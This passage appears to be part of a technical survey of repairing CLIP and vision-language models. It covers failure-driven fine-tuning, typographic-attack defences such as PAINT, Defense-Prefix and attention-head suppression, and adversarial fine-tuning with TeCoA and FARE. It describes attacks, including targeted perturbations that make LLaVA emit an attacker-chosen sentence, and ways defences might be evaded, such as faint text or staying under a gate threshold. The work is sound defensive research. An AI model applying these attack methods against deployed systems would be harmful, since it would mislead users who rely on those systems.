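Paraphrasing the independent position questions lowered the repaired model's accuracy from 96.8% to 87.3%, still far above the original model's 62.0%. On a separate set of photographs with one object under another, Qi and Wang asked whether the first object was under the second and whether it was on it. The original model answered both questions correctly for 84.5% of the photographs, but the repaired model did so for only 26.4%. The repaired model usually answered "yes" to both. None of the 24,000 questions in its repair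 data contained the word "under", and only 53 of the 12,000 replay examples did. When the questions used "below" and "above" instead, the repaired model was right for 99.6% of the same photographs, and it also chose the right caption for all of them.

CLIP models trained on false captions take a similar shortcut when they treat any changed caption as wrong. In tests by Kamath and colleagues, one fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 ranked the original caption above a false one in 87.6% of cases. When a reworded but true caption also had to rank above the false one, the model succeeded in only 48.9% of cases, barely better than the original CLIP's 46.8%. Fine-tuning also lowered the average similarity between images and their original captions from 0.234 to 0.160, which could disrupt any system that accepts or rejects images at a fixed similarity threshold.

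For semantic adversarial images, the misleading object could become the shortcut. If every training picture with an elephant has the label "cat", CLIP may learn to associate elephants with cats. A developer could test for this by removing the cat from the pictures and checking whether the fine-tuned model still predicts "cat".

### How much it helps to select failures

The table includes random pairs to test whether the search for failures was necessary. The judges had verified these pairs too, but only 22.9% of them were failures. Selecting failures added 8.5 points on a final set of held-out failures but only 0.8 points on the independent pairs, with an interval of −0.8 to 2.5. This comparison uses one training run per version.

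AdaVision showed a similar pattern. Its advantage over ordinary pictures was much larger on the classifier's known faults than on the out-of-distribution sets. Jiang and colleagues found that failure-oriented pictures beat generic generated ones by 0.5 to 1.0 points on average across six benchmarks.

In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit in one area, reading documents. They trained a vision-language model with 460 million parameters, small enough for a phone, and used a larger model to find its weaknesses. Training on data aimed at those weaknesses gave a document-reading score of 72.5, compared with 70.3 for the same amount of random data. In the other three areas, the advantage was only 0.1 to 0.7 points. The larger model also wrote explanations and new questions for the targeted data, so the choice of failures may not explain the whole difference.

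Selecting failures probably matters more when they are rare. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on more than half of the position pairs, so even a random sample contained many useful examples. But ordinary photographs would contain few of the odd combinations that make CLIP confuse a cat with a dog.

### Forgetting and replay

Replay protected some abilities. Without it, the score on RePOPE fell from 93.2 to 78.6 because the model answered "yes" far too often. Yet the version without replay did slightly better than the full method on both the held-out failures and the independent pairs, so a developer who relied on those two tests would have concluded that replay was unnecessary.

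Replay did not preserve the model's ability to compare two pictures, a task missing from the replay data. Accuracy on this test fell from 74.3% to 48.4% after training on replay alone and to 41.5% after training on failures alone, so the drop did not come from only one part of the data. The original model usually described both pictures before choosing. After training, it answered with a single word and often chose the same picture for both captions.

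The score is the share of cases in which the model chooses different pictures for the two captions, multiplied by its accuracy in those cases. For the original model, this is 77.2% × 96.3% = 74.3%. For one run of the repaired model, it is 48.6% × 97.0% = 47.1%. The repaired model chose different pictures much less often, but was as accurate as before when it did. Asking it to describe the pictures before choosing recovered 10.7 points on average, so part of the drop came from a change in how the model answered rather than a loss of its ability to compare.

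Hashmi and colleagues found the same need for replay in a model whose SigLIP-2 image encoder they also trained, at a low learning rate. The model's document-reading score fell from 71.3 to 61.8 when one training stage used only new data. The score was 70.9 when they mixed in the earlier data and used separate learning rates for different parts of the model.

They also found a fault that did not show up in their 17 benchmarks. On 395 prompts that called for long answers, the share of answers that got stuck in repetition rose from 1.0% to 4.3% during the first four stages of training, while the average benchmark score improved. A final stage that trained the model to prefer normal endings over repetitive ones reduced the share to 0.25%, or one answer in 395.

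### A checklist for testing a repair

Qi and Wang recommend verifying the failures, testing on independent pairs and on tasks the model was not trained on, and using examples from sources other than the generator that produced the training data. The following checklist extends their advice to CLIP-style models.

1. **Inspect the labels before and after filtering.** Even after verification, 5% of the training answers that Qi and Wang checked were factually wrong.
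2. **Use an independent test set.** Draw the inputs regardless of whether the model failed, label them without looking at its answers, and include cases that are rare in the training data.
3. **Look for shortcuts.** Hide the picture, or the object that determines the label, and see how often the model is still right. Report separate results for inputs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.
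4. **Train comparison models.** One should use the same number of ordinary, verified examples, and another only the replay data.
5. **Test abilities outside the training set.** For CLIP, these include other lists of classes, image retrieval, and any language model that uses its encoder.
6. **Change the source and the format.** Use new wording, pictures from another collection or generator, and another way of answering.
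7. **Check the scoring program.** The repaired model appeared to gain 6.5 points on MMBench, a general benchmark, but the official program could not read 7.4% of the original model's answers. With a more tolerant program, the gain disappeared.
8. **Repeat the training.** Adding two-picture examples to the replay data improved the two-picture test by 28.9 points in one run and by 2.6 in another.
9. **Search the fine-tuned model again.** This completes the loop.

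## Typographic attacks: retraining the model or editing its attention heads

Typographic attacks do not have the labelling problem that affects many other discovered failures. A program can write a wrong class name on a correctly labelled photograph without changing the correct label, so a developer can generate as many training examples as needed. Researchers have traced much of the effect to a small share of the attention heads in CLIP's image encoder. A developer can therefore either retrain the model on the attack or switch off those heads.

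### Retraining and averaging the weights

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, took the first route. Their method, PAINT (Patching with Interpolation), starts by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder on the task that needs repair. The text encoder's class embeddings stay frozen, so the model can still classify with any list of captions. PAINT then averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

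$$\theta_{\text{patch}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With α = 0.35, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.40 ends up at 0.27. Setting α to 0 gives back the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. Ilharco and colleagues choose α using held-out images from the repaired task and from a task they want to protect, usually ImageNet. Trying another value does not require more training. (Values of α are not always comparable between papers. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024), which uses PAINT as a baseline, attaches α to the original weights instead.)

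Earlier research had found that averaging two networks' weights often preserves accuracy when the networks share part of their training, as they do here. This result is not obvious, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

To create the repair data, Ilharco and colleagues used a program to add wrong class names to scene pictures from SUN397. They then tested the repaired CLIP ViT-L/14 on 110 photographs of real objects with misleading notes attached. Its accuracy rose by 41 percentage points, although the repair data included none of the classes in the photographs. Its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point.

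PAINT also raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points on nine other classification tasks on which CLIP did poorly, again lowering ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Repairing the model on one task sometimes improved its accuracy on related tasks. After training on pictures with 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects, the model's accuracy at counting 3, 7 or 10 objects rose from 59% to over 99%. But repairing it on one set of satellite images lowered its accuracy on another by 1.3 points.

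Averaging matters even more when a developer searches and retrains repeatedly. Ilharco and colleagues repaired the smaller ViT-B/32 on the nine tasks one after another. Without averaging, the mean of its accuracy on the repaired tasks and on ImageNet fell 4.6 points below the original model's. With averaging after each repair, the mean rose by 11 points. Some forgetting remained, especially in small models.

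### A learned prefix for the captions

PAINT changes the image encoder, so anyone who has stored image embeddings must recompute them. Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, left both encoders unchanged. They trained a single vector that acts as an artificial word, which the user inserts before the class name in each caption. Adding this prefix before "mouse" in "a photo of a mouse" is meant to make the caption match a picture of a dog with the word "mouse" on it less closely.

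The training loss has two parts:

$$L=-\log p_{\text{prefix}}(y\mid \bar{x})+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{plain}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{prefix}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, x̄ is the same image with a wrong class name written on it, and y is the correct class. The subscripts show whether the captions include the prefix. The first part rewards the right answer on the attacked image. The second, weighted by λ = 3, penalises any difference the prefix makes to CLIP's answers on the original image. Without the second part, average accuracy on unaltered images fell from 60.9% to 55.4%.

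Azuma and Matsui compared the prefix with PAINT and with an earlier defence by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, which applies a learned linear map to CLIP's embeddings. All figures are average percentage accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Method | Ten ordinary test sets | The same sets with added text | Three sets of real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear map | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
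| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

PAINT did best on text added by a program, while the prefix did best on real photographs. Fine-tuning a whole encoder probably makes it easier to learn the particular look of the synthetic text than training a single vector, which can hold little such detail. Azuma and Matsui's version of PAINT gained only 8 points on PAINT's own 110 photographs, not 41. They used a smaller model and different training pictures, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the gain depends heavily on the setting.

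The prefix also works in other systems that compare images with captions. One is RegionCLIP, an object detector whose image encoder was fine-tuned from CLIP's. When RegionCLIP was given the correct boxes, the prefix raised its score on attacked COCO pictures from 25.0 to 41.0 and barely changed its score on ordinary ones. The prefix cannot help a large vision-language model that uses only CLIP's image encoder, because such a model never compares the image with a caption.

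### Switching off the heads that carry written words

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) edited the image encoder without fine-tuning it. They first trained simple classifiers on the class token at each layer, some to predict the object in the picture and others to predict the word written on it. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. Word information increased after attention layers, not after MLPs, which suggested editing the attention heads.

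To find the responsible heads, they added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)}$$

A_t(x) is the attention that the class token pays to patch t of image x through that head. The fraction is the share of this attention that falls on patches with text. The search for heads to switch off then proceeds as follows:

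1. Rank all the heads by their score.
2. Switch off the next head on the list and measure accuracy on ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes), with and without added text.
3. If accuracy on the attacked images has not improved, switch the head back on and move to the next one.
4. Stop once accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no improvement.

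Switching off a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero while leaving its contributions to the image patches unchanged. The search selected 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and at most 10% of the heads in any model.

The edit raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet-100 images by 17 to 22 points across five OpenCLIP models and lowered accuracy on unattacked ones by at most 0.7 points. The largest drop on unattacked images in any test was 1.7 points, when ViT-L classified types of aircraft. Hufe and colleagues also tested WhyLesionCLIP, the skin-image model that Dreyer and colleagues had used in their melanoma repair. On one test set, misleading text lowered its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the edit raised it back to 81.4%.

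### Finding the heads with few or no labels

Dyslexify needs labelled pictures because it measures accuracy after each change. Its score also considers only where a head looks, and a head can attend to a word without passing it on. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, which appeared in July, measured what the head passes on as well. They drew random directions in each head's output space and computed, for each direction and each patch j,

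$$A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

Each patch's value is A_j(V_j − F), where A_j is the head's attention to the patch, V_j is how strongly the patch's content points in the chosen direction, and F is the attention-weighted average of V over all patches. The value is positive if more attention to the patch would strengthen the head's output in that direction. With invented numbers, if F is 0.4, a text patch with A = 0.3 and V = 0.9 has a value of 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.15. A background patch with A = 0.1 and V = 0.2 has a value of −0.02, which the method counts as zero. The method suppresses heads whose positive values are more concentrated on text patches than those of other heads in the same layer.

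The search used 1,280 images without class labels and took less than a minute on one graphics processor. Dyslexify's search on all of ImageNet-100 took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L, although Hufe and colleagues say searching a much smaller sample selects nearly the same heads.

In November, the same group published *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version that can also work without added text. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, on the output of each head, then checked how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another. A feature for Siamese cats responds to pictures that look alike, while a feature for lettering responds to product labels, posters and watermarks that otherwise have little in common. The method gives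 heads with many features like the lettering one a low "clarity score" and suppresses those heads.

The table gives average accuracy, as a percentage, over five models from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 typographic attacks that Azuma and Matsui collected. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image-editing model added words as neon signs, billboards and other objects.

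| Method | Ordinary ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify, with the July method's small data budget | 81.3 | 67.0 | 72.8 |
| July method | 81.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| November method, clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 75.3 |
| November method, clarity score with gate | 81.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |

The November paper's largest gain was on photographs of everyday objects with words on sticky notes, where ViT-H/14 rose 46.9 points, from 39.4% to about 86%. The July paper reports a rise from 46.1% to 82.2% for the same model on nominally the same set, but the percentages are consistent with 160 photographs in November and 180 in July. More than half of the November paper's extra gain comes from its lower starting point. On the two larger test sets in the table, the simpler July method did slightly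 better.

The choice of heads matters. Liu and colleagues also switched off 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each model, each the same size as the set chosen by clarity score. The average change in accuracy on attacked pictures ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9, and average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points.

Their paper reports that performance on clean images drops by up to 1%, which is the average for the clarity score. The largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points. A gate reduces this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on images without text, but it also weakens the protection somewhat.

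### What each repair needs and what it removes

No available study directly compares PAINT with the head edits on the same model. On PAINT's photographs, Dyslexify raised the accuracy of an OpenCLIP ViT-L from 61.8% to 76.4%, a gain of 14.6 points compared with PAINT's 41. These gains are not directly comparable, because a model that starts at 61.8% cannot gain 41 points and PAINT used OpenAI's weights. Editing appears to need less data and computing time, but the evidence does not settle which method protects better.

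Editing attention heads weakens CLIP's ability to read text, which some users need. Hufe and colleagues tested how often CLIP could match a picture of a word with the right entry in a short list. After the edit, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. They advise against using the edited models where reading text is useful. Retraining could do similar damage, since it also teaches the image encoder to disregard words, but the main results for PAINT include no reading test after the typographic repair, and Liu and colleagues leave this measurement for future work.

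A developer who keeps the original weights can reverse all these repairs. The prefix is the easiest to undo because stored image embeddings work with or without it. The developer can switch a suppressed head back on without a second copy of the encoder, and the gate turns the head on or off separately for each image.

Hufe and colleagues got better results than Dyslexify with a simple alternative, using a text detector to find writing in each image and blurring it before classification. On attacked ImageNet-100 images, blurring gave higher accuracy for all five models, including 79.6% against Dyslexify's 68.8% for ViT-G. It changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, whereas editing the heads adds no work after the initial search. The case for editing the heads is weaker if a developer can accept that extra step.

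The edits also help large vision-language models much less, because these models usually receive the image patches and not only the class token. Dyslexify leaves the patches unchanged, so written words can still reach the language model. Liu and colleagues instead set the whole output of the selected heads to zero. In the July tests, this raised average accuracy on attacked questions by 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 1.5 for Gemma 3 12B, but barely changed it for InternVL3.5. Even the easiest attacks had lowered Gemma's accuracy from about 95% on ordinary pictures to about 50%, so the edit recovered only a small part of the loss. In the November tests on Gemma, zeroing random heads from the same layers helped just as much, except on the hardest questions.

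### An attacker who knows about the edit

None of these defences has been tested against an adaptive attacker. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test is infeasible for Dyslexify because written text gives an attacker no gradient to follow. This is unconvincing, since an attacker can try many words, fonts, sizes and positions on the edited model and keep whatever works. Some attacks succeed even without a search. With randomly chosen words and positions, the edited ViT-L scored 72.2% on attacked ImageNet-100 pictures, compared with 79.5% on ordinary ones.

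An attacker may not be able to evade the edit just by changing the word. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letter shapes produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, which suggests that the selected heads respond to how writing looks rather than what it means. Liu and colleagues say that heavily warped or very faint text could plausibly get around their defence, as could attacks on heads they did not select. The gate may be another weakness, because text that keeps a head's output just below the threshold would pass through unchanged.

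### Suppressing background concepts

Editing can also target misleading content other than text. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edited parts of heads in an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 without using any images. A head transforms the information it carries by a matrix W, which singular value decomposition splits into a sum:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term reads one direction u from a token and writes another direction v, with strength σ. Gentile and colleagues described each output direction with a few phrases. One direction, for example, matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". A language model then identified the directions related to backgrounds, and the researchers set σ to zero for those directions.

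Waterbirds is a set of pictures that places birds against backgrounds from the wrong habitat. The edit raised overall accuracy on this set from 73.5% to 82.7%, and raised accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6% for the combination of bird and background on which the model was least accurate. Removing whole heads gave 81.8% and 68.0%, while removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered both figures.

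The same technique did little against unsafe content. When the model had to retrieve safe pictures for unsafe captions, the edit raised the success rate only from 29.3% to 29.5%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3%, though it started from different weights and did worse on safe queries.

Waterbirds is a favourable case because the background is never the right answer. In the cat and elephant example, removing everything related to elephants might stop CLIP from answering "dog", but it would also make CLIP worse at recognising elephants.

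## Fine-tuning on perturbations regenerated at every training step

Most of the repairs described so far used examples collected before training began. TeCoA and FARE, which fine-tune CLIP's image encoder against pixel perturbations, instead run PGD on each batch just before the weight update and discard the perturbations afterwards. The model therefore has no fixed set of adversarial examples to memorise.

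### Evidence from older classifiers

The case for regenerating the examples comes largely from work between 2014 and 2021 on image classifiers with no text encoder. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tried something close to a fixed collection in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They computed patterns that shift each colour value by at most 10 levels out of 255 but change a network's answer on most images they are added to. One pattern changed the answer of VGG-F, an ImageNet classifier, on 93.7% of the validation images.

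They then computed ten patterns in advance, added one of them at random to about half of the training images, and trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training set). A new pattern, computed against the fine-tuned network, still changed 76.2% of its answers. After a second round with ten fresh patterns, the figure was 80.0%. A large fixed collection would probably do better, because a network can learn to ignore ten patterns without becoming robust in general.

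Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already regenerated the examples throughout training. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every colour value by the whole budget in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The training loss gave equal weight to the clean image and the attacked one. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to a quarter of the colour range, this training cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, so the gain came from searching for harmful changes, not just from varying the images.

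Regeneration does not help if the attack is too weak. A one-step attack produces a narrow range of perturbations, and *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) warns that a model can learn the patterns in how they are made. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness against PGD. The problem was milder with a small budget, because one step then often finds nearly the same perturbation as many steps.

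The failure can also be sudden. In one training run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy against FGSM jumped around epoch 13, while accuracy against ten-step PGD collapsed. A developer who measured accuracy only against FGSM, the attack used in training, would have seen an improvement. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports PGD accuracy dropping to 0%. Its simple safeguard is to run PGD on a small batch of images during training and stop when accuracy against it falls.

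### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, applied adversarial fine-tuning to CLIP using text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). Ordinary adversarial training can damage zero-shot classification, which *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes to a broken link between image and text embeddings. TeCoA keeps CLIP's class captions as the training targets, so the fine-tuned encoder still works with any list of class names.

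For an image x of class y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ is the text encoder, and t₁ to t_K are the captions of the K classes. The loss resembles the first half of CLIP's original loss, except that it compares each image with all K class captions instead of the captions in its batch. CLIP's code also multiplies similarities by 100, which the formula leaves out. With that factor, a cat picture with similarity 0.27 to "cat" and 0.24 to "dog" has a loss of about 0.05. If an attack shifts the similarities to 0.25 and 0.27, the loss rises to 2.1.

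For each batch, PGD perturbs the images to raise this loss, and the weight update then changes the image encoder to lower it, as is usual in adversarial training. The caption embeddings stay the same.

Each update treats the perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the best perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and PGD finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

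Mao and colleagues report that TeCoA improved robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains an addition to the input and leaves the encoder unchanged. It worked better than fine-tuning when the loss did not use the captions, and worse when it did.

Their training used two steps of PGD, a budget of 1/255 and ten epochs. Schlarmann and colleagues later trained the same model, ViT-B/32, with ten steps and two epochs. Both recipes use a total of 20 attack steps on each training image. The new one raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 54.6% to 70.3% and robust accuracy at 1/255 from 35.8% to 53.2%. On 13 other datasets, average clean accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 53.1%, and robust accuracy stayed at 38.2%. The gains were therefore mainly on the dataset used for training. The new recipe also used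 a different optimiser, so the stronger attack may not explain all of the improvement. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used the new settings in its own tests of TeCoA.

### FARE

Schlarmann and colleagues identify two faults in TeCoA's loss. The first is that it uses only the captions of the ImageNet classes. An update that separates these 1,000 captions better may distort the embedding's similarity to every other caption, and the loss does not penalize this distortion.

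The second fault is that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. Training could double the length of one picture's embedding and halve another's without changing the loss. Zero-shot classification would not change either, but language models that use the encoder receive unnormalised vectors and have adapted to the original lengths. A developer could correct this fault by retraining the layers that connect the encoder to the language model, but Schlarmann and colleagues see no easy remedy for the first fault within TeCoA's approach.

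Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), drops the captions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_org, and uses its output as the target:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

PGD searches for the altered image z whose embedding is furthest from the original model's embedding of the clean image. The weight update then moves z's embedding back toward that original embedding. The clean image is also a permitted choice of z, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the clean image's new and original embeddings. A low loss therefore means that the encoder is hard to attack and that its embeddings of clean images are close to the original model's.

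Training begins with two identical encoders, so the distance for an unaltered image is zero. Because the gradient of that distance is also zero, PGD has to start from a random point within the budget. FARE needs no labels, so a developer could train on any collection of pictures without checking what they show.

### What the similarity bound guarantees

FARE's loss does not mention text, yet zero-shot classification depends on similarities between images and texts. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. If φ_FT is the fine-tuned encoder, then for every image x and text t,

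$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2,\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2\big)}$$

The bound follows because cosine similarity rescales every vector to length 1, so a similarity can't change by more than the distance between the two rescaled image embeddings. Part of that distance comes from the shift, and part from dividing the two vectors by different lengths. Each part is at most the size of the shift divided by the vector's length, which gives the factor of 2.

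Suppose the original embedding of the cat picture has length 20 (an invented value), and fine-tuning moves it by 0.1 without making it longer. Then no similarity can change by more than 2 × 0.1 / 20 = 0.01. The similarity to "cat" stays at 0.26 or above and the similarity to "dog" stays at 0.25 or below, so the answer remains "cat". The proof works for any two vectors, so the same guarantee applies if 0.1 is the distance between the fine-tuned model's embedding of an attacked image and the original model's embedding of the clean image.

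Real shifts are much larger. For FARE trained with a budget of 4/255, the average squared distance on clean ImageNet pictures was 47.6, or a shift of about 6.9. At length 20, the bound would be 0.69, while the gap between "cat" and "dog" in the example is 0.03. The shift would have to stay below 0.15 to guarantee that answer. The theorem explains why reducing FARE's loss tends to help, but only tests can show whether the model still classifies correctly.

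Under attacks at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original CLIP embedding was 903.8 for the original CLIP and only 81.9 for FARE. TeCoA with the same budget averaged 292.7 on clean pictures, so attacked pictures in FARE stayed closer to their original embeddings, on average, than unaltered pictures did in TeCoA.

### Training set-up and cost

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs, perturbing each image with ten PGD steps of size 1/255. They trained TeCoA and FARE this way, each at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The names TeCoA-2, TeCoA-4, FARE-2 and FARE-4 below give the method and budget. With 128 images per batch, two epochs amount to about 20,000 weight updates.

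They estimate that fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. CLIP's developers trained for 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion images in all. Two epochs of ImageNet are about 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of that number. But every image needs ten attack steps before the update, so the attack takes most of the compute and makes the work per image roughly eleven times as large.

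This is cheap enough to regenerate every example. Generating 2.6 million pictures with NatADiff would take one graphics card more than eight years.

FARE computes its loss from the class token alone, although LLaVA uses the patch tokens from the layer before the encoder's output. The theorem about embeddings therefore does not apply directly to LLaVA. Including every token in the loss took more memory and did not improve results. Dyslexify's edits also targeted the class token and left the patch tokens vulnerable to attack. Fine-tuning may avoid this limitation because it changes weights that process all the tokens.

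### Results in LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B with each fine-tuned version and left the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives their 2024 results, averaged over two captioning tests (COCO and Flickr30k) and two question-answering tests (TextVQA and VQAv2). The attacker had full access to each model, including the fine-tuned encoder.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
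|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE-2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE outperformed TeCoA in every column at the same training budget. On clean images the advantage was nearly 10 points, and FARE-4 beat even TeCoA-2, which was trained against a weaker attack. Under attack at 4/255, the advantage was much smaller and came almost entirely from captioning. TeCoA-4 did slightly better on VQAv2, by 31.7 to 30.5. The averages mix two kinds of score, because captioning scores can exceed 100 and question-answering scores cannot.

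Even the best encoder lost more than half of its score under attacks computed against it, but attacks computed for the original encoder did almost no harm to the new ones. On COCO captions, LLaVA with FARE-4 scored 102.4 on clean images and 105.3 on images that Schlarmann and colleagues had perturbed to fool LLaVA with the original CLIP. (The second test used only 500 images, which probably explains the higher score.) The score fell to 40.9 when they computed new perturbations against FARE-4, so testing only on the old images would have greatly overstated its robustness.

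They also ran targeted attacks to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell stocks. They tried six sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image.

| Encoder | Success at 2/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 100% |
| TeCoA-2 | 0% | 3.3% |
| FARE-2 | 0% | 2.0% |
| TeCoA-4 | 0% | 0% |
| FARE-4 | 0% | 0% |

This is a large improvement, but the claim in the paper's abstract that such attacks are "no longer possible" is too strong. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate of this attack could still be as high as 2%. A failed attack can also leave the caption wrong. For example, with TeCoA-4, LLaVA described an attacked picture of a yellow train as a yellow bus at a gas station.

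The number of attack steps also affects the success rate. With 500 steps instead of 10,000, the same attack on the original CLIP succeeded only 59.3% of the time at 2/255. Untargeted scores are just as sensitive to the strength of the attack. At 4/255 on a sample of COCO pictures, OpenFlamingo with FARE-4 scored 55.6 under an earlier attack and 21.7 under Schlarmann and colleagues' stronger attack.

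Hossain and Imteaj (2024) repeated the comparison in *Sim-CLIP* while testing their own method. FARE-4 again produced better captions than TeCoA-4, and none of 100 targeted attacks succeeded against either. But FARE-4's COCO score at 4/255 was 83.5, twice what Schlarmann and colleagues had measured. The undefended CLIP also scored higher, at 13.5 instead of 3.1, so the attack was probably weaker.

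Their method, Sim-CLIP, compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which again does not constrain the vectors' length. Sim-CLIP still produced better captions than FARE on clean and attacked images. This suggests that the second fault Schlarmann and colleagues found in TeCoA matters less in practice than the first.

The fine-tuned encoders also lowered LLaVA's scores on clean images. On POPE, a hallucination benchmark, its average score fell from 84.5 with the original CLIP to 80.8 with FARE-2, 76.3 with FARE-4 and 72.2 with TeCoA-4. Accuracy on science questions with pictures fell less, from 64.5% to 62.3% with FARE-4. The fine-tuned encoders could also replace the original CLIP in the larger LLaVA-1.5 13B without further training, with similar losses. The larger model's COCO score fell from 119.1 to 111.9 with FARE-2 and 101.4 with FARE-4.

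### Results in zero-shot classification

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested the encoders on ImageNet and 13 other classification datasets, using two attacks from the standard AutoAttack test suite. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
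| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA did best on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on, and lost much more accuracy elsewhere. TeCoA-4 matched the original CLIP on clean ImageNet images, but its accuracy at recognising car models fell from 77.9% to 37.9%. FARE-4 reached 63.8% on the same task. This is consistent with the first fault, since TeCoA's loss doesn't include captions from outside ImageNet.

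When trained with the same perturbation size, neither method is clearly better outside ImageNet. FARE-2 was 7 points more accurate than TeCoA-2 on clean images but 6.5 points less accurate under attack at 4/255. It is more useful to compare encoders with similar clean accuracy, such as FARE-4 (61.1%) and TeCoA-2 (60.0%). Of these, FARE-4 was more robust by 2.3 points at 2/255 and 5.4 points at 4/255. FARE therefore has the better tradeoff for developers who can accept lower accuracy on ImageNet itself.

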